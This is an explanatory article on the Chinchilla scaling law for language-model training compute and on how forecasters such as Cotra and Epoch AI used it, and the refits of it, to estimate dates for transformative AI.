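# Jordan Hoffmann's Chinchilla scaling law in forecasts of AI progress

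## What Hoffmann's team found and how a scaling law becomes a forecast

The Chinchilla scaling law is a formula for dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text used to train it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published it in March 2022. It replaced a 2020 law from OpenAI that favoured very large models, and people who forecast AI progress had to work out how the change affected the dates they had predicted.

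*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) set out the scaling law, with Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre as equal lead authors. NeurIPS named it an Outstanding Paper that year under another title, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*. Hoffmann had joined DeepMind in 2020, according to the news site OODA Loop, and in April 2024 Silicon Republic reported Hoffmann's move, via the start-up Inflection AI, to lead Microsoft's new AI office in London. Other people made the forecasts based on the law. The paper gives no date for any AI milestone, and Hoffmann appears to have published no timeline forecast since.

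A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and C ≈ 6ND. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in full for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were within about 10% of 6ND.

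Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. A split between N and D is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a given C. The OpenAI and DeepMind laws give different compute-optimal splits.

### Two ways to spend a larger budget

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the answer that developers first adopted. Kaplan's team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the training data as C^0.27. With 100 times more compute, a developer following the Kaplan law would use about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. Hoffmann's team found exponents close to 0.5 for both, so with the same increase a developer would use about ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

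Developers had followed the older advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own law could not hold indefinitely. Under it, data grew so slowly with compute that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that amount of data could support. They estimated that this would happen near 10^24 FLOP, within a factor of ten either way, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. By 2021, Gopher's training run, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, was already in that range.

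### The experiment

Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens.

The training-curve method tracks loss during training. The team trained each model size for four different lengths and, at each of 1,500 levels of compute, picked the run with the lowest loss. The model sizes in those runs grow as C^0.50, where C is compute.

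For the IsoFLOP method, Hoffmann's team fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At a given budget, both a very small model trained on a lot of data and a very large model trained on little data do badly, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to estimate that best size, which grows as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

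The parametric method fits a single equation to the final losses of all these runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text and remains however large the model or dataset. The term in N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term in D is the loss added by finite data. Minimising L while holding 6ND equal to C gives a best model size that grows as C raised to β/(α + β), where α is the exponent on N and β is the exponent on D. With the unrounded exponents, the best model size grows as C^0.46 and the best amount of data as C^0.54.

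The exponents 0.46 and 0.50 are close, but the gap between their predictions grows over a long extrapolation. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens according to the training-curve method and about 94 trillion according to the fitted equation. Forecasters who rely on "the Chinchilla law" have to choose which version to use.

For Gopher's budget the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla at the upper end of the range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule Chinchilla cost 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10^23. The fitted equation gives these losses:

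| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Making the model four times smaller raises the predicted loss by 0.03, and the extra data lowers it by 0.09. The net gain looks small, roughly the difference between guessing among 7.3 equally likely tokens and guessing among 6.9. The improvement was much more visible on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The equation doesn't predict that jump, so a forecaster needs a further argument to get from loss to ability.

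In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score about 15 months early. It used about as much training compute as Gopher, so a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have had no warning of the improvement.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effects of model size and training data, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which had lowered the loss in the team's smaller tests. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. But in a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by their law outperformed a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's.

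### Why the two laws differed

Hoffmann's team attributed the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. A model measured partway through had not yet settled, so its loss was higher than if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann's team argued that Kaplan's team therefore underestimated how well short runs work and misjudged how much data larger budgets need. Hoffmann's team added that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

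Two papers from 2024 found other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) point to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are the table that turns each token of the vocabulary into numbers. The omission hardly matters in a model with billions of parameters, but in a model with ten million other parameters the table can be half of the total. Pearce and Song restated Hoffmann's loss equation without the embeddings and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range. The best size then grew as C^0.74, or as C^0.78 with the constants that the research group Epoch AI later refitted to Hoffmann's data. Kaplan's exponent was 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

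In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used over 900 training runs to reproduce the Kaplan result and then remove its suspected causes one at a time. They started from Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88; the familiar 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed per step. The table shows the exponent on model size for two datasets after each change.

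| Cumulative change | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the model's last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises. In Kaplan's setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire best run for the smallest models. Hoffmann's team had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, but this moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last correction reached Hoffmann's value without any decay. Hoffmann's law was right, but his team's explanation of why Kaplan's differed seems to have been mostly wrong.

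The two reconciliations differ in how much weight they give each cause. Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to parameter counting, while in Porian's sequence of corrections, the corresponding step closes a little under half of it. Both teams trace the Kaplan exponent to features of small models that fade as models grow. This is a concern for forecasters, who use such laws to extrapolate from small models to very large ones.

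### How well the law has held up

The near-equal split has held up under considerable checking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts for all 50 models listed in Hoffmann's paper differ from those given by a standard formula, by as much as 15.2%. Refitting the law with corrected counts changed little, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by a constant shifted the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets. Adding a constant to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew, which is roughly what leaving out the embeddings had done to Kaplan's law.

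*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, for both Hoffmann's models and a newer collection called Farseer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 training tokens per parameter as the standard rule, although developers now often train small models on far more tokens than that to make them cheap to run.

The fitted equation is less well supported. It adds the size and data penalties as though neither affected the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show in *Skaling* that the two interact, and that the equation is least accurate where a model has far too much or too little data for its size. They fitted the equation to their own small runs and used it to predict three much larger ones. Its predictions were off by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for a version with one extra exponent for the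 interaction. On a loss of about 2, an error of 5% is 0.1, nearly twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The two equations' best ratios of tokens to parameters also diverge as compute grows, and differ by a factor of 100 at the compute of the largest current runs.

Some of the trouble comes from how researchers fit such laws. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the IsoFLOP parabolas. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that researchers cannot separate the effects of model size and data if every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters. They screened 24 published designs for enough variety in the ratios, and 13 failed. Hoffmann's passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

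Equal scaling looks secure within the range that researchers have measured, but there is less evidence for it far beyond that range. Hoffmann's team had already seen a slight curvature in their results, which suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than equal scaling implies.

### From a law to a date

A compute-based forecast starts with an estimate of how much training compute a given capability needs. The forecaster then projects the compute available to the largest training run in each future year, using trends in spending and hardware prices. Many forecasters also account for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. The forecast date is the year in which the available compute reaches the requirement. Because every input is uncertain, the result is usually a spread of probabilities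 over years.

Because compute grows exponentially, the effect of an error on the forecast date depends on the ratio by which the estimate is wrong. If available compute grows fourfold a year, an estimate of the compute required that is ten times too low delays the date by about 1.7 years. If growth slows to 1.5 times a year, the same error delays it by almost six years.

The scaling law is used at the first step, and it can make the forecast date later or earlier depending on whether the forecaster starts from model size or performance. A compute-optimal model with 100 times the parameters needs about 550 times the compute under the Kaplan law and 10,000 times under the Chinchilla law. If compute grows fourfold each year, the difference delays the date by about two years. For a forecaster who starts from performance, the date moves forward by a year at the same rate of growth, because by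 Hoffmann's fitted equation a model of about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens would match Gopher's predicted loss with a quarter of Gopher's compute.

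## Biological Anchors: did the new law mean later or earlier transformative AI?

Ajeya Cotra wrote the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's main method first fixes the size of the AI model, then works out how much training data a model of that size needs. Forecasters disagreed about whether the Chinchilla law should make the report's estimated date earlier or later.

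### How the 2020 model works

Cotra starts from the human brain and estimates that a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Neural networks of a given type perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, so she can estimate the model's size from the computation it uses. Her central estimate is 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

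The compute needed for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × N^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. The last part, K × N^α, is the number of data points needed to train a model with N parameters. This is where a scaling law enters. Cotra's central value for α was about 0.8, so doubling the parameters called for 74% more data.

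Cotra based her exponent largely on Kaplan's results and machine-learning theory. It is much higher than the exponent in Kaplan's compute-optimal split, where data grows only as N^0.37. Changing from Cotra's exponent to Chinchilla's was therefore a much smaller step than changing from Kaplan's.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, so she used three ranges for it. She combined them with three other ways of deriving a compute requirement from biology. The medians below come from Cotra and the weights from a summary by Epoch AI.

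| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-like running cost, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-like running cost, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-like running cost, 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
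| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. Epoch AI gives slightly different medians for some anchors. The draft's numbers were still changing, as the Alignment Newsletter warned.

Cotra turned the requirement into a date by projecting how much compute developers could afford. She assumed the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

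### The case for later dates

Under the Chinchilla law, data grows in proportion to parameters, so α is 1. Suppose a transformative model must be 100,000 times larger than current models. With α at 0.8 it needs 10,000 times the data, and with α at 1 it needs 100,000 times. The model is the same size either way, so the required compute rises tenfold.

Cotra accepted this reasoning in a 2022 update on her personal timelines. She wrote that because her report sets the model's size from estimates of brain computation, the new law meant training would take more data than she had thought. Her median date for transformative AI still moved earlier, from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030.

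The changes that outweighed Chinchilla had little to do with scaling laws. Cotra had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to set off rapid change, and that this would take a smaller model and a shorter horizon than automating science as a whole. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that language models scaled up to roughly brain size would suffice. Finally, she found that she had underestimated the compute a dollar could buy in 2020 by almost a factor of ten, which was enough by itself to cancel a tenfold rise in the compute requirement.

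Tenfold is probably too high for Cotra's model. The factor depends on the model size from which the forecaster extrapolates. If the starting point is GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the new law raises the requirement at Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters by a factor of about 4.4. Cotra's report also uses a probability distribution for α rather than a fixed value of 0.8. A LessWrong commenter who looked it up found substantial weight on data growing at least as fast as the parameters, so the forecast had already partly allowed for Chinchilla.

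The change also matters mainly for the three network anchors, which have 65% of the forecast's weight. The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use a scaling law. The genome anchor does, but it assumes a model of about 750 million parameters, well within the range researchers had already tested, so the exponent makes little difference.

Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter provides another check. Under that rule, a language model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens and about 10^31 FLOP, the same as Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor. The match is partly luck, because her figure assumes a typical horizon of 32 subjective seconds and a language model's is closer to one second. But a correction of one order of magnitude or less is small compared with the seven orders that the three network medians span.

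### The case for earlier dates

A forecaster who starts from performance reaches the opposite conclusion, because after Chinchilla a model could reach any given loss with less compute. Cleo Nardo (2022) worked this out in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had trained shortly before. Nardo wrote it during a six-hour work trial for Epoch AI.

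Hoffmann's fitted equation gives PaLM a predicted loss of 1.94. A model with 45 billion parameters, trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, would have the same predicted loss and need 25.1% of the compute. Nardo estimated that Google spent about $12 million on training PaLM and could have saved $9 million.

Nardo's figure of 585 billion tokens for PaLM's training data looks too low. Epoch AI puts PaLM's training compute at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies roughly 770 billion tokens. With that count, the equation gives a share of about 28%, so the conclusion barely changes. The equation is a bigger source of doubt, because when Epoch AI tried to replicate Hoffmann's fit, it concluded that many results relying on the fitted constants, including some of its own, might need revision.

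As an illustration, the table converts both effects into years, using a different annual growth rate for effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) in each row. The top row combines Cotra's trends for the period after 2025, when she expected growth to slow. The middle row uses the rate that her model and a later one by Tom Davidson assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The bottom row uses a later estimate of the actual rate.

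| Annual growth in effective compute | Requirement ten times higher | Requirement cut to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years later | 1.5 years earlier |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years later | 1.1 years earlier |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year later | 0.6 years earlier |

Subtracting one effect from the other would be a mistake, because the first is calculated for a fixed model size and the second for a fixed loss. Counting the whole compute saving also risks double counting, because Cotra's model already includes a trend for algorithmic progress, which covers reductions in the compute needed for a given loss. At her assumed rate, a fourfold saving would have taken four to six years. Only the part of the saving that came sooner than her trend predicted should change the forecast date.

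### Which quantity should stay fixed?

Readers of Cotra's update found it odd that a cheaper way to train models could push back the forecast date for transformative AI. One of them pointed out that developers could still train a brain-sized model on the smaller amount of data at the same cost as before, so finding a better option should only bring the date forward.

The objection holds if the original forecast was that a brain-sized model trained on data scaled as N^0.8 would be transformative. Chinchilla showed that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same money, but this doesn't make the brain-sized model any less capable.

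Cotra's reading also assumes that the brain's size is a good guide only for a model trained on enough data to make full use of its parameters. If Kaplan's results understated how much data a model needs for this, the old requirement was too low and the date should be later. One reply to the objection put the assumption in biological terms: if evolution trained the brain about optimally for its size, a brain-sized model also needs the optimal amount of data.

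There is little independent support for that assumption. Cotra chose the model's size by comparing the compute needed to run it with the compute a brain uses, which doesn't show how well trained a brain is. The method also has the awkward consequence that transformative AI can't arrive until a model needs enough compute to run, however capable smaller models become in the meantime. For anyone who can observe what current models do, the reduction in training compute needed to reach a given loss is a better guide to whether the forecast should move earlier or later, although how loss translates into ability remains uncertain.

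### Is the human brain undertrained?

Some forecasters used the law to question the brain-sized target. By Chinchilla's ratio, people have far too little data for the size of their brains. Nardo assumes that a person takes in 100,000 words a day, at two tokens a word, which comes to about 3.7 billion tokens over 50 years. (Nardo's post gives 5.48 million, an error that a commenter pointed out.) A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 3 × 10^14 parameters should have more than a million times as much data.

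A commenter on a newsletter summary of Hoffmann's paper concluded that a model much smaller than the brain could match human performance if its developer trained it compute-optimally. The reply gave an evolutionary reason to expect brains to be undertrained. Doubling the data a brain learns from might mean doubling the length of childhood, which raises the risk of dying before having children. Doubling the brain's size requires more energy, but that may be the smaller disadvantage. For a developer who looks only at training compute, doubling the data is no worse than doubling the parameters, because both require the same amount of compute.

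Taken literally, the argument implies that human-level performance was implausibly close in 2022. A transformer with 3 × 10^14 parameters and 3.7 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under Chinchilla's rule, the best use of that compute is a model of about 230 billion parameters. Human-level performance would therefore have required less than three times the compute used to train PaLM, which was released that year.

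The argument's weak point is the assumption that brains and transformers follow the same law. Hoffmann's team measured one type of network learning from ordinary text. People choose much of what they learn from and study in a planned order. Their brains may also learn better from each example, which would change the best ratio of data to size. Another commenter thought the argument might even support the opposite conclusion. If evolution did much of the brain's training, then the brain has had an enormous amount of data, and biology restricted its size instead.

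Nardo suggested anchoring on the data people receive instead of the size of their brains. Developers who follow Chinchilla increase training data faster than before, so they would reach a data target sooner. But GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were already about 80 times what a person receives in a lifetime, and GPT-3 was not transformative. Nardo's alternative assumes two million years of ancestors who each received 100,000 words a day, which gives 146 trillion tokens. On Nardo's trend lines, language models would reach both that total and Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters around the start of 2030 at the historical rate. With Chinchilla's split, they would reach the data total in late 2027 but the parameter count in 2033, so whether the forecast moves earlier or later depends on the anchor.

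A human data anchor is also very hard to estimate. One LessWrong commenter included sight and the other senses and estimated that a person takes in 10^15 bits by about age 30. Nardo's estimate for a lifetime of words comes to less than 10^11 bits, at 20 bits per token.

### Room to learn from less data

Nardo also argued for earlier dates by comparing language models with people. Under the Kaplan law, models mainly lacked parameters, and the brain has far more of them, so it gave no reason to think models could manage with fewer. Under the Chinchilla law, models mainly lack data, and people learn from much less of it. Nardo concluded that researchers should expect to find improvements in data efficiency.

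Felix Hofstätter replied that this could just as well mean later dates, because new ideas are harder to count on than more hardware. Nardo answered with the analogy of a marathon runner who reaches halfway in 90 minutes and then turns out to have had untied shoelaces, so an observer should now expect a faster finish. Another commenter, Paradiddle, objected that the runner knows how to tie a shoelace, while researchers did not yet know how to make models learn from less data, and research programmes can stall for a long time.

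The comparison with people shows that greater data efficiency is possible, which is a reason to put some weight on faster algorithmic progress. But it gives no rate of progress, so forecasters can't turn it into a number of years.

### The two laws at very large scale

For very large training runs, Hoffmann's equation predicts a higher loss than Kaplan's. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* expresses both laws in terms of compute. As compute grows, Kaplan's loss keeps falling towards zero, while Hoffmann's levels off at 1.69. The predictions are close at 10^22 FLOP, where Kaplan's is 2.10 and Hoffmann's is 2.14. At 10^31 FLOP, Cotra's short-horizon median, they are 0.74 and 1.71.

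Kaplan's formula reaches a loss of 1.69 at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but under Hoffmann's equation that loss is a floor that no amount of compute can reach. Nardo declined to treat the gap as evidence for longer timelines, because Kaplan's curve cannot be right at that scale, as Kaplan's team had recognised. A forecaster who had set a target loss by extending Kaplan's curve would have to replace the target. The flattening of Hoffmann's curve also does not by itself mean that abilities level off, because it isn't clear how much ability a model gains as its loss approaches the floor.

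According to a note added later, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) does not take Chinchilla into account, and its author had not checked how the new results would affect the estimates.

### How the forecast has fared

Davidson's model, a 2023 successor to Biological Anchors, added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks) from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with AI companies' plans for the next few years. Crox's comparison was used in a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, to work out why Cotra's forecast had come out so late.

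Alexander attributes the forecasting error mainly to algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected better algorithms to make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring the growing length of training runs.

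Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of the model least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly towards a goal that nobody had yet reached. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

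The growth rate of training compute matters far more than the Chinchilla correction. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34. Closing that gap takes about 20 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and about 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold, a difference of nine years. At those same rates, a tenfold change in the requirement shifts the date by only one or two years. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030.

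The anchors themselves distorted the forecast less. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten finds that the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. He also cites a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra's model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices, but Hobbhahn wanted probability distributions that change over time. With such distributions, the 2020 forecast would probably have given more weight to early dates.

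## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: from predicted loss to a date

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set out Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecasting method that starts from a model's performance instead of the size of a brain. They estimate how low a language model's loss must fall before an expert can no longer tell its scientific papers from those of human scientists. They then use the Chinchilla law to calculate the training compute needed to reach that loss.

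Epoch AI's main assumption is that indistinguishability implies competence, so if nobody can tell a model's papers from scientists' papers, the model must be able to do the work behind them about as well as scientists can.

### From loss to a number of tokens

Barnett and Besiroglu split a model's loss into the irreducible loss in Hoffmann's equation and the excess above it. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writing.

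Excess loss also determines how quickly an ideal judge can tell the two kinds of text apart. This judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given passage. Starting from even odds, the judge multiplies the odds after each token by the ratio of the two probabilities. In logarithms, these updates add up, and on human text they grow on average by the excess loss per token. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. (A nat is the unit of both evidence and loss when the logarithms are natural.)

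Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need some fixed multiple of the ideal judge's tokens. They call this multiple the slowdown factor. The average number of tokens a human judge needs is the model's k-performance:

k ≈ slowdown × 2.2 / excess loss

A forecaster chooses the k that a transformative model would need, solves for the excess loss, and uses Hoffmann's equation to find the smallest training run that achieves it.

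The result is an upper bound because a model can be very good at a task without doing it as a person would. For example, a Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to recognise as a program. Developers may also find a more efficient way to automate science than imitating scientists. The bound is "soft" because it holds only if the scaling law and the other assumptions do. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and recommends making that more obvious.

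### A worked example

Epoch AI takes 5,600 tokens as the length of a typical scientific paper. The median guess among its staff for the slowdown factor is 53, so a model that can fool a human judge for 5,600 tokens must fool an ideal judge for about 105. Spreading 2.2 nats over 105 tokens gives an excess loss of 0.021 nats per token. By Hoffmann's equation, the model that reaches this loss with the least training compute has 43 trillion parameters and takes about 5 × 10^30 FLOP to train, roughly eight million times as much as Chinchilla. Chinchilla's own excess loss is about 0.25, so on the same assumptions a human judge would recognise its writing after about 470 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

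The example simplifies the paper's definitions by using 2.2 nats, the threshold at which the judge stops, instead of the average. The average is lower because a judge who is 90% sure is wrong one time in ten. Barnett and Besiroglu's formula puts it at 1.76 nats, which lowers the permitted excess loss to 0.017 and raises the compute to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

The other simplification concerns whose text the judge reads, since loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while k-performance counts tokens the model wrote. The two measures usually agree when the gap is small, but a model that occasionally writes something no person would is easier to detect than its loss suggests. Sempere raises a similar problem with rare giveaways, such as the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures.

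Under Hoffmann's fit, the required compute grows roughly as the length of text, k, to the power 6.5, so doubling k multiplies the compute by about 90. Epoch AI's staff gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k, with a median of about 21,000, nearly four times the length of a paper. At that median, the example requires about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

### Can the law bear this much extrapolation?

The method treats the irreducible loss as the true unpredictability of human text. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett's post announcing the method, objected that the irreducible loss is only the lowest loss that one type of model can reach with one kind of training on one dataset. Another type of model could have a different minimum, so a model could get close to its own minimum and still be easy to tell from a person.

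Even if the interpretation is right, the forecast depends on a gap smaller than the measurement error. In the example, the model's loss must be within 0.021 nats of the floor, but the floor has a standard error of 0.03 in Epoch AI's later refit of Hoffmann's data. Videau and colleagues also found that Hoffmann's form of equation missed by about 2.5% on average in its furthest extrapolations on the Farseer models. At a loss of 1.7, that is an error of about 0.04 nats, twice the required gap.

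Another reader of Barnett's post worried about the mix of training data. Developers have probably already used most of the scientific papers they can get. Adding other text could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science.

The slowdown factor is the least certain input. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring it by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to stop as soon as they are 90% sure who wrote it. On its page, Epoch AI still says there are no reliable data on the factor and calls it perhaps its most subjective input. Sempere doubts that the factor is a constant, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it, and thinks people are more likely to misread some of the evidence as pointing the wrong way.

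Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though perhaps still better than the alternatives. In a comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett personally estimated that transformative AI would require around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. This estimate was lower than the model's raw output, partly because the method gives an upper bound.

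### The 2024 refit

Two years after Hoffmann's paper, four Epoch AI researchers, including Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, tried to reproduce the equation the Direct Approach relies on (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). Without the original data, they recovered 245 training runs from a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, so each loss was precise only to about 0.01. They left out five runs that used very little data for their model size and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

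Hoffmann's team reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The published equation also recommends about 70 tokens per parameter for a model trained on Chinchilla's compute budget, whereas Hoffmann's team used 20 for Chinchilla, in line with their other two methods.

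Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original lead authors, confirmed the cause. The team's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. It stopped early again each time the team re-ran it to estimate the uncertainty, so the answers barely moved and the intervals came out far too narrow. Printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 added a rounding error that inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

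The refit changes the worked example a great deal:

| | Hoffmann's printed fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size penalty | 406.4/N^0.34 | 482.0/N^0.348 |
| Data penalty | 410.7/D^0.28 | 2,085.4/D^0.366 |
| Parameters needed | 43 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Training tokens needed | 1.9 × 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Training FLOP needed | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^28 |

The requirement falls a hundredfold, mostly because the data penalty shrinks faster as the dataset grows. Rounding Hoffmann's exponents accounts for slightly less than a factor of two of this drop, since the unrounded exponents give a requirement of 2.7 × 10^30 FLOP.

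Schaeffer and colleagues accept the explanation, and the refit brings Hoffmann's third method into line with the other two. But a 2024 post on the blog The Shape of Code, *Chinchilla Scaling*, reported errors in how the Epoch AI team had extracted the data. The refit is also imprecise for large training runs, leaving anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter plausible at 10^26 FLOP.

To see what the correction would do to the forecast, researchers at Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI scenarios, put both sets of coefficients through an Epoch AI notebook. Their results are in Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, published in May 2024:

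| | Hoffmann's fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |

Restoring the five omitted runs brought the date forward much further. Convergence Analysis warned against treating 2044 as an updated forecast, because the notebook's assumptions differ from those of Epoch AI's main model, which gave much earlier dates.

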